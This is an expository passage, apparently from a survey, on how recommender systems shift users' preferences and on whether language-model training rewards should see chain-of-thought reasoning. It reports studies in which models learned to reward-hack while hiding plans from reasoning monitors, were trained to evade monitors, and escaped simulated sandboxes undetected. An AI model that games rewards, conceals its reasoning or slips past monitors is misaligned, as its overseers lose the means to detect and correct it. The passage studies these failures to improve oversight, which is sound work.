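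Suppose the system in the video example can also recommend conspiracy videos. The user clicks on 60 per cent of them from the start, and they gradually change how the user sees the world. With tastes held at their default values, conspiracy videos get 60 clicks and gardening videos 50. A system with the path-specific objective recommends conspiracy videos because the objective leaves out their effect on the user. The system radicalises the user as a side effect of serving an existing taste, even though it has no incentive to do so.

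### Estimating preferences and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, include users' preferences in the objective. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. From one user's history, the network estimates that user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. Before deploying a new recommender, one can run the network forward with it to forecast how preferences would change.

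Deciding which changes are bad is harder, so Carroll and colleagues instead list a few "safe shifts" and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if recommendations were random, which stands in for how tastes would develop without the system's influence. For each one, the penalty compares how much users like the items they chose with how much they would have liked the same items under the safe preferences:

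penalty = engagement under current preferences − engagement under safe preferences

If a recommender has turned a gardener into a fan of angry videos, the user now chooses angry videos, and the gardener's original tastes would have valued them much less. Adding both penalties to ordinary engagement and rescaling gives

objective = engagement (current) + ν₁ × engagement (initial) + ν₂ × engagement (natural)

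Here "natural" refers to preferences under random recommendations, and the designer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes tend to shift towards whatever they expect to see. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably and so produce more engagement, which gives a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to shift users towards those tastes. The table gives total engagement under each set of preferences.

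| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | **16.05** |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but for items that its users would originally have disliked on balance. With the penalty, the items were ones that users would originally have liked on balance, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" the paper describes. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so their high totals confirm that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what is good for users.

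Myopic recommenders also shifted users' preferences, though less. Making a system myopic is another way to remove the incentive to tamper, but like the path-specific objective, it does not prevent the side effects.

The recommenders in the table trained on the simulated users themselves. A company would have to train on its model of users, so Carroll and colleagues also tried that. The penalised recommender still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true sum. The estimates put the recommenders in the correct order, so they could help a company choose between them. A company that instead approved any recommender with an estimate above a fixed threshold might approve a manipulative one.

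### What each method must know about users

A path-specific objective gives the system no incentive to change users' tastes or to preserve them. The penalty does give it an incentive to keep tastes near the safe ones, because the system's score depends on what users actually choose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a recommender that actively stops people from changing, and they include natural shifts partly for that reason.

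A large enough gain from manipulation can also outweigh a penalty. In a simplified version, the score adds actual clicks to the clicks that the user's original tastes would have produced. Gardening videos score 50 + 50 = 100 and angry videos 74 + 20 = 94, so the system chooses gardening. If the user came to click on 95 per cent of angry videos instead of 80, angry videos would score 87.5 + 20 = 107.5 and the system would choose them. A heavier penalty would prevent this, but the designer has to set the weight without knowing how much manipulation could raise the score. Under the path-specific objective, angry videos would still score 20.

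Neither method handles the conspiracy videos. They are already worth 60 clicks under the user's original tastes, so a penalty based on those tastes is small. To detect the harm, the designer would have to measure beliefs directly and decide which changes are bad, and both methods are meant to avoid those steps.

Freezing preferences at their starting values requires the least information, because the designer needs only an estimate of what users liked at the beginning. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user becomes interested in politics independently of the system, it will keep recommending very little political content because its estimate of their preferences is out of date. A better default has to separate changes that would have happened anyway from those the system caused.

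In both methods, that separation requires the most knowledge. For a path-specific objective over several steps, the designer would have to know how a user whose tastes formed under one recommender would respond to another's choices. No experiment can observe this combination, so the designer must rely on simulation or further assumptions. The causal diagram must also be complete, since any route it omits stays open to the system. Carroll and colleagues' method requires records from a varied set of past recommenders and a formula for how preferences lead to choices. Its estimates held up well when this formula was somewhat wrong, at least for simulated users.

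Both methods also inherit any flaws in the baseline. Random recommendations influence users too, and a user who has spent years on a platform has no untouched preferences to return to. An explicit mask needs no information about a baseline, but it wouldn't remove the incentive either.

### What Twitter's ranking measured and left out

Real platforms rank posts by engagement because broader goals give little guidance about which post to show next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) notes that Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that this ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological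 feed did.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured some of what the predictions left out. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives differences between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary within the chronological feed.

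| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
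| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | **−0.18** |

Users rated the tweets selected for engagement slightly higher overall, so engagement gave some indication of what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred those in the chronological feed. A reasonable average hid a category where the score was misleading, as it did with Robometer's accuracy on different kinds of failure.

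Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility compared with the engagement feed, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Adding this missing variable to the ranking therefore reduced hostility but may have made the feed more one-sided. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

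The study audited Twitter's ranking at a single point in time and didn't change what anyone saw. It therefore shows which posts the ranking selected and how people reacted to each, but not whether months of exposure changed the participants. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

One explanation for the mismatch is that the ranking algorithm treats some engagement as a sign of preference when it isn't. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), a study of the same platform under its new name, finds that the feed amplifies posts at odds with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. In that case, the algorithm observes the reply but not the reason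 for it. The paper does not test this feedback loop causally.

### Rankings that include an omitted outcome

Researchers outside the platforms can now test alternative feed rankings with browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added more flagged posts to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds.

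Participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger while using the feed changed by about 5 points out of 100 in the expected directions, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. However, participants who saw fewer flagged posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, so a larger study might have found a small drop in engagement.

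In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or a control group for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The new rankings changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from a range of credible outlets, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

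Together, the new rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it had recently widened over two and a half years in the United States. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level, which would be weak evidence by itself because it was one of ten main outcomes. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

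Time on the platform fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. In the four-attribute calculation, the omitted attributes competed with the rewarded ones for a fixed budget, so improving the omitted attributes at the optimum would have meant reducing the rewarded ones. The result on X suggests that its ranking was not at such an optimum, at least for time spent on a desktop computer, and could have improved on both kinds of attribute.

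Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news and posts challenging stereotypes, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these additions may have displaced posts people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly affecting experience. Adding news reduced polarisation about as much, by 0.044, but worsened experience by 0.068.

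Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of three feeds covering roughly 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters while promoting constructive dialogue. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and users continued to enjoy the platform.

None of these experiments trained a system to maximise the new scores. The extensions applied fixed rules to posts that people had written for the existing algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would have a reason to write more constructively. Creators would also have a reason to learn which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate, and a recommender trained on those scores could learn to favour posts that the classifier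 wrongly scores highly. Six months of re-ranking doesn't test how accurate the classifiers would remain under those conditions.

### Evidence that a feed changed its users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a deployed feed can change political opinions. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their views on current issues more conservative. The researchers report that these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

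Switching users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. This may help explain why earlier experiments that replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. It also makes the chronological feed a less reliable guide to what users would like without the algorithm's influence, which is the kind of baseline that path-specific objectives and preference penalties need.

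The results partly support the idea that political beliefs are stable. Opinions on current issues changed within weeks, but the experiment detected no change in which party people identified with. A designer who treated political views as one delicate variable would miss that difference.

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering only if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. A change in users' opinions is therefore not enough to show tampering. A simulation can create that world by deleting one arrow from the causal diagram, but it has to assume how users change in the first place. A field experiment observes how real people respond, but nobody can retrain X's algorithm on people whose tastes never change, so the experiment can't rule out that X promoted activists simply because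 their posts attracted immediate engagement.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. If a system is rewarded for changing users' tastes, a path-specific objective can remove that incentive. If it only predicts the next click and changes users as a side effect, there is no such incentive to remove, and the ranking system would have to measure the effect itself. A platform could look for evidence by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained either for long-term engagement or only for the next click, then showing both groups the same test posts. If tastes moved further under the long-term recommender, and towards content that earns more engagement, tampering would become more likely as an explanation. The difference could still be a side effect, since the two recommenders would also have shown users different content.

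## Training language models with their reasoning shown to or hidden from the reward

A path-specific objective keeps users' tastes out of a recommender's reward so that the recommender gains nothing by changing them. Developers of language models face a similar decision about whether the reward should depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning often shows what the model is about to do. Including it in the reward lets developers penalise a bad plan, but the penalty also gives the model an incentive to leave the plan out of its reasoning.

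### What a penalty on reasoning teaches

Suppose a model gets 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. It solves the problem properly in 40 per cent of honest attempts, so an honest attempt gets 0.4 points on average. The model can also cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and deducts 1 point whenever it finds a plan to cheat. The table compares a simple cheat, which the model can usually carry out without writing out its reasoning, with a complicated one that it has to work out in writing.

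| What the model does | Simple cheat, no penalty | Simple cheat, penalty | Complicated cheat, no penalty | Complicated cheat, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| Cheats, plan written down | **0.9** | −0.1 | **0.9** | −0.1 |
| Cheats, plan unwritten | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty makes honesty the best choice only when the cheat is complicated. When the cheat is simple, the model does best by cheating silently, which earns just 0.1 points less than cheating openly before the penalty.

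Google DeepMind's safety team bases its case for preserving written reasoning on hard tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) accept that reasoning often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer, but say this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. They argue that on hard tasks the model can't succeed without the reasoning, so the reasoning should be informative. The same argument is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

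The table's last column assumes that the model writes its plan plainly or not at all. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, found that penalising certain words in a model's reasoning could remove the words without changing how the model solved the task. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that the need to reason in writing guarantees that the information is in the text, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. For that, they rely on the tendency of models that learned from human text to think in ordinary language.

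### Withheld because it is informative

The masks in earlier sections removed inputs, such as brightness, that had no bearing on what people wanted. Reasoning, by contrast, is relevant, and developers hide it from the reward so that it remains good evidence about things the reward can't measure, such as whether code does anything beyond passing the tests.

Reading the reasoning has already revealed changes that a score would not show. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded or overseen as reinforcement learning went on. If a grader had penalized such remarks, the models might have stopped making them while remaining just as focused on the grading.

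Once a language model's reward depends on its reasoning, clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model can change what it writes and still do the same thing. Holmström's 1979 theorem, by which pay should depend on any signal that adds information about effort, seems to support showing the reasoning to the reward, but it assumes that a worker can influence the signal only by changing how hard he works.

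A monitor can still read reasoning that is hidden from the reward, as long as the monitor's verdict has no effect on training. Unlike a correct mask on brightness, hiding the reasoning deprives the reward of useful information. Training will keep reinforcing some cheats that the plan in the reasoning would have revealed, and the developer accepts this so that the monitor can keep catching them.

### Training runs that penalised reasoning

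Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this trade-off in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researchers trained a language model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its reasoning for reward hacks, such as making the tests pass without writing the required function. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning.

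Google later saw a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

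These percentages understate the increase in silent hacks, because hacking itself seems to have become more common. If hacks rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen it fall by 61 per cent and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

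The change also makes reasoning that mentions no hack weaker evidence that there wasn't one. If one attempt in five was a hack at the start, an attempt whose reasoning mentioned no hack had about a 3 per cent chance of being one. By the end, that chance would have been about 11 per cent.

Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had hidden the reasoning from the reward. In that second run, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the same thing would happen in a larger one. At the end of it, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks.

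Deliberately training a model to evade a monitor can make its reasoning much less revealing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass a set of visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that often failed a second, hidden set of tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor flagged 1.4 per cent of that version's hacks. Because they selected the version for its concealment, this is an extreme case and may not be typical.

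Training against a detector doesn't always teach a model to evade it. *hacktrace* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to a detector's score for cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B without the penalty, 95.9 per cent of its passes came from cheating. With a strong penalty based on a detector fitted to the model's internal states, 4.0 per cent did. Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating, and the models learned to evade a detector that relied on word frequencies.

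A model can change its wording more easily than the internal activity that produces its code, which may explain why the internal detector held up and the other didn't. Written reasoning is also wording, so the internal detector's success gives little support for penalising reasoning, but it does weaken the general claim that any detector becomes useless once training depends on it. In longer training on the smaller Qwen3-8B, the *hacktrace* policies had a cheating rate of zero after 260 to 360 steps, compared with 50.9 per cent under a penalty based on the model's own reports. With half the penalty, however, they did worse than under the self-report penalty.

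### Graders that saw reasoning by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed similar accidents in the training of released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists Anthropic's accidents. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, to the reward, apparently because it had not settled whether to avoid this.

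The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests that somebody read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. A program can run a second test on far more episodes. It changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

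Redwood Research initially praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning hidden from graders during training. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that some of its graders had received the reasoning. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking.

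OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had little effect, because seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can use the model's reasoning had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no difference in that measure.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare remarks. If the model mentions a wish for power in one attempt in a thousand, and the affected grader marks it down whenever it grades such an attempt, the penalty reaches only 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times too high because of a multiplication error). That is too few to change the average score or the standard measure, but it could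 still teach the model to stop making the remark. Redwood considers this unlikely, but if it happened, OpenAI would have lost the kind of evidence that would have led it to investigate.

Training is so extensive that even such a small share is hard to dismiss. OpenAI had run experiments in which various amounts of training on reasoning did not change the reasoning, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any model it has released. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that rare admissions might change under much less training pressure.

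### When the reward reads only the answer

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not prevent training from changing it. Redwood notes in its review that training on outputs alone has also been observed to change reasoning, and considers it plausible that this matters more than OpenAI's accident did.

One explanation is that models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers. The same network writes both, and models sometimes do their thinking in the answer. If training teaches a model to sound polished and harmless to a reader, the habit may carry over to reasoning that no grader reads. Redwood Research's account of the Anthropic errors includes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that this spillover explains more of the difference than the errors do.

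Reinforcement learning can also change a model's reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer. When an attempt scores well, ordinary training makes every part of it more likely, including the reasoning. Suppose a grader sees only the final answer and deducts 1 point for admitting a shortcut. If 60 per cent of attempts with frank reasoning end in an admission, but only 20 per cent of those with guarded reasoning do, the average deduction is 0.6 points for frank reasoning and 0.2 for guarded reasoning. Training will therefore favour guarded reasoning, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

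Developers could block this second route by letting the penalty adjust only how the model writes its answer from given reasoning. Anwar and colleagues separate two training signals this way for a different purpose, applying one only to the reasoning and the other only to the output. Some habits could still carry over, because both signals adjust the same network. Using separate networks for reasoning and answers might fully prevent this, but it would make the system more complicated.

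A model whose reasoning is hidden from the reward can also pick up habits from older models. According to Redwood's review, OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could learn from one whose reasoning had been penalised. A developer who mistakenly penalises one model's reasoning may therefore not be able to correct the mistake just by fixing the grader before training the next model.

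### Why some researchers would grade the process

Hiding the reasoning does not solve the original problem with outcome rewards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) considers science questions where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model that can't derive the answer does better to guess and check than to give up, and a lucky search earns the same reward as a derivation. The paper suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome, but this is a conjecture it has not tested in training.

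Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues more generally that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of what developers want, including training on its outward behaviour. He doesn't see why training on behaviour should be acceptable in principle and training on a model's internals forbidden, and thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish. Some things may even be easier to specify using the model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

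The strongest objection is that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect", as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 in a passage the essay quotes. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train only on the final output and never on the method or on the tools that analyse it. John Wentworth goes further and objects to training against detectors of bad outputs too, since this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the training that makes today's chatbots usable.

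Grading each step may also reward steps for looking convincing, the problem Prat found with watching fund managers' bets. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking persists under step-by-step supervision through what it calls "logical camouflage".

The essay leans towards using more detectors in training, as long as they are strong and varied and developers hold others back for testing. A held-back detector can show whether the model has improved or only learned to satisfy the detectors used in training. This compromise is reasonable for detectors that work in different ways, but less promising for two monitors that read the same reasoning, because a model that stops writing down its plans evades both.

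Much also depends on what the reasoning is rewarded for containing. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, which the essay lists as related work, is named for three ways that a reward for reasoning can relate to the rest of training. The penalty in the coding example conflicts with the reward for passing tests, because the model needs the plan to pass the tests but must hide it to avoid the penalty. A reward for reasoning in English doesn't conflict with passing tests in this way, and a reward for checking its work may help the model pass them.

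OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* trains on reasoning in a way that may avoid the conflict. The model learns to imitate examples in which the reasoning recalls the developer's safety rules and applies them to a request, and the answer follows from that reasoning. This stage does not reward the model for reaching a forbidden result while hiding its plan. Developers' policies are therefore narrower than a ban on all training that touches reasoning. Google's policy, as Dragan and Popa describe it, is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

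### Reasoning that nobody grades

A reward computed without the reasoning has a blind spot there, and the theorems on omitted variables suggest how the reasoning may change. Plain English and private shorthand earn the same reward if they lead to equally good answers, but training will favour shorthand if it works slightly better. *o1 is a bad idea*, an essay about OpenAI's first reasoning model, warns that rewarding better answers could in principle lead a model to develop its own internal language. The best reply is that models start from human language, and nothing pushes them away from it unless another way of reasoning earns more reward. That reply holds only while the pressure for efficiency stays weak, which it may not, because long reasoning takes a lot of compute.

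To measure the effect of direct pressure to be brief, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a reward that favoured shorter reasoning when the answer was correct. Another language model then gave the reasoning two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer and one for whether a person could understand it. The final score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

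| Test | Score before training | Score after 200 steps | Loss later recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

All three scores fell, even though nobody penalised any particular content. This is the case where an omitted variable competes for a resource, here length. The losses were modest after 200 steps, and the model's reasoning was still mostly complete and readable. Shah and Farquhar still think developers should prepare for a time when they can no longer rely on written reasoning, and they expect to depend next on other ways of controlling AI systems.

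### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

The last two columns of the table come from a second stage of training, in which Anwar and colleagues tried to restore what had been lost. They had no monitor in the loop and no labels for bad behaviour. They rewarded the model for writing reasoning that made its own output easier to predict:

reward = (1 / length of output) × [log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | prompt, reasoning) over all attempts)]

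The second term averages over the reasoning from several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose one of four attempts cheats. If its reasoning states the plan, the cheating code might have a probability of 0.8 after that reasoning and 0 after the other three, for an average of 0.2. The bracket is then log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If the reasoning gives no hint of the plan, the code might have a probability of 0.2 after all four, and the bracket is log(1), or 0.

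A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase means it is about to cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how much training can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning, so a phrase can't easily acquire a new meaning. They also cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, which concentrates training on the least informative attempts.

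Under the limit, the model can earn the reward either by exposing what it was already doing or by switching to behaviour that its reasoning explains better. It could also draft the answer in its reasoning, which would make the output easy to predict without revealing why the model chose it. The higher ratings for completeness suggest that drafting isn't the whole explanation, but rewarding reasoning for information about the output doesn't directly guarantee that it reveals the model's motives.

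*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses two graders. The first reads the model's reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether the model will produce a particular outcome, such as a deliberately wrong answer. The second reads the answer without the reasoning and checks whether the outcome occurred. The model earns 4 points if the first grader correctly predicts that the outcome will occur, gets nothing if the grader correctly predicts that it won't, and loses 2 points if the prediction is wrong. A wrong answer planned openly in the reasoning therefore earns more than an honest right one, and the paper acknowledges that the reward does not guarantee general accuracy.

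Anwar and colleagues avoid that incentive and give the model no particular monitor to learn to satisfy. When they applied their method to the model that had learned to evade its monitor, the share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Without the limit on changing what reasoning leads to, the monitor flagged 54.5 per cent of hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1 per cent of the other attempts. When the model was rewarded simply for writing more, to about the same length, the monitor flagged only 3.9 per cent of hacks, so the extra length explains little of the gain. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than six hacks in ten.

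## Tests of monitors and judges given more or less of an agent's record

The number of hacks a monitor catches depends on what the model writes down and how much of it the monitor receives. A separate group of experiments varies only what the monitor receives. Researchers label records of what agents did and show the same records to a monitor in different forms, for example with and without the reasoning. Others do the same with judges, which are language models that decide whether an agent completed its task.

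No agent trains during these comparisons, so the records can't change in response to the judge. The results measure detection or agreement with people, not what an agent would learn if the judge's verdict became its reward. Detection is what matters to a company that only wants to supervise an agent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests in its early work on monitorability (2026) that such measurements could help decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

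### Monitors that receive reasoning, actions or both

An ideal monitor could never do worse with more to read, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures the value of written reasoning as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of one that reads only the prompt. Real monitors have limited capacity and fall short of this ideal. Anwar and colleagues separate three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning omits what the monitor needs, the reasoning is hard for anyone to understand, or the reasoning is clear but the monitor still gets the answer wrong. Adding the agent's actions may supply what the reasoning omits, but it also gives a weak monitor more to misread.

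Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, compared monitors that received only the reasoning, only the actions or the whole record. In five of their eight tasks, each question came in two versions, one of which included the correct answer as the user's guess. If this hint makes a model right more often, some of its correct answers must depend on the hint, and a good monitor should notice:

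share due to hint = (success rate with hint − success rate without hint) / success rate with hint

score = share of correct hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint / share due to hint, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of the questions right without the hint and 80 per cent with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint then depend on it. A monitor that attributes 30 per cent of those correct answers to the hint scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The score includes no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would get the maximum score of 1.

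This study used small open models that run the same layers several times for each token, which lets them compute more without writing more. When the researchers told one model not to mention the hint and raised the number of passes from four to eight, the reasoning-only monitor's score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. The score of a monitor with the whole record also trended downward. On three other tasks, where the hint was a condition to take into account, the extra passes hardly affected the reasoning-only score but significantly reduced the actions-only score. Which of these two monitors loses less accuracy therefore depends on the task, which is a reason to keep both.

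All these hints were harmless, and a model might treat a plan for sabotage differently. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports monitoring failures even on tasks the model could not do without its written reasoning. This weakens Shah and Farquhar's argument that reasoning should be informative whenever a task is hard enough to require it. The paper's measure also has a loophole, since a model could get a perfect score by naming every factor as influential.

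### Results from the newest models

A detection rate measured on one set of agents may not hold for newer ones, which can be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

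Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about this model, reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

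AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version without its safeguards, refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes. The 45 per cent figure excludes these refusals, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The test doesn't show how many of the other escapes a monitor that also read the reasoning would have caught.

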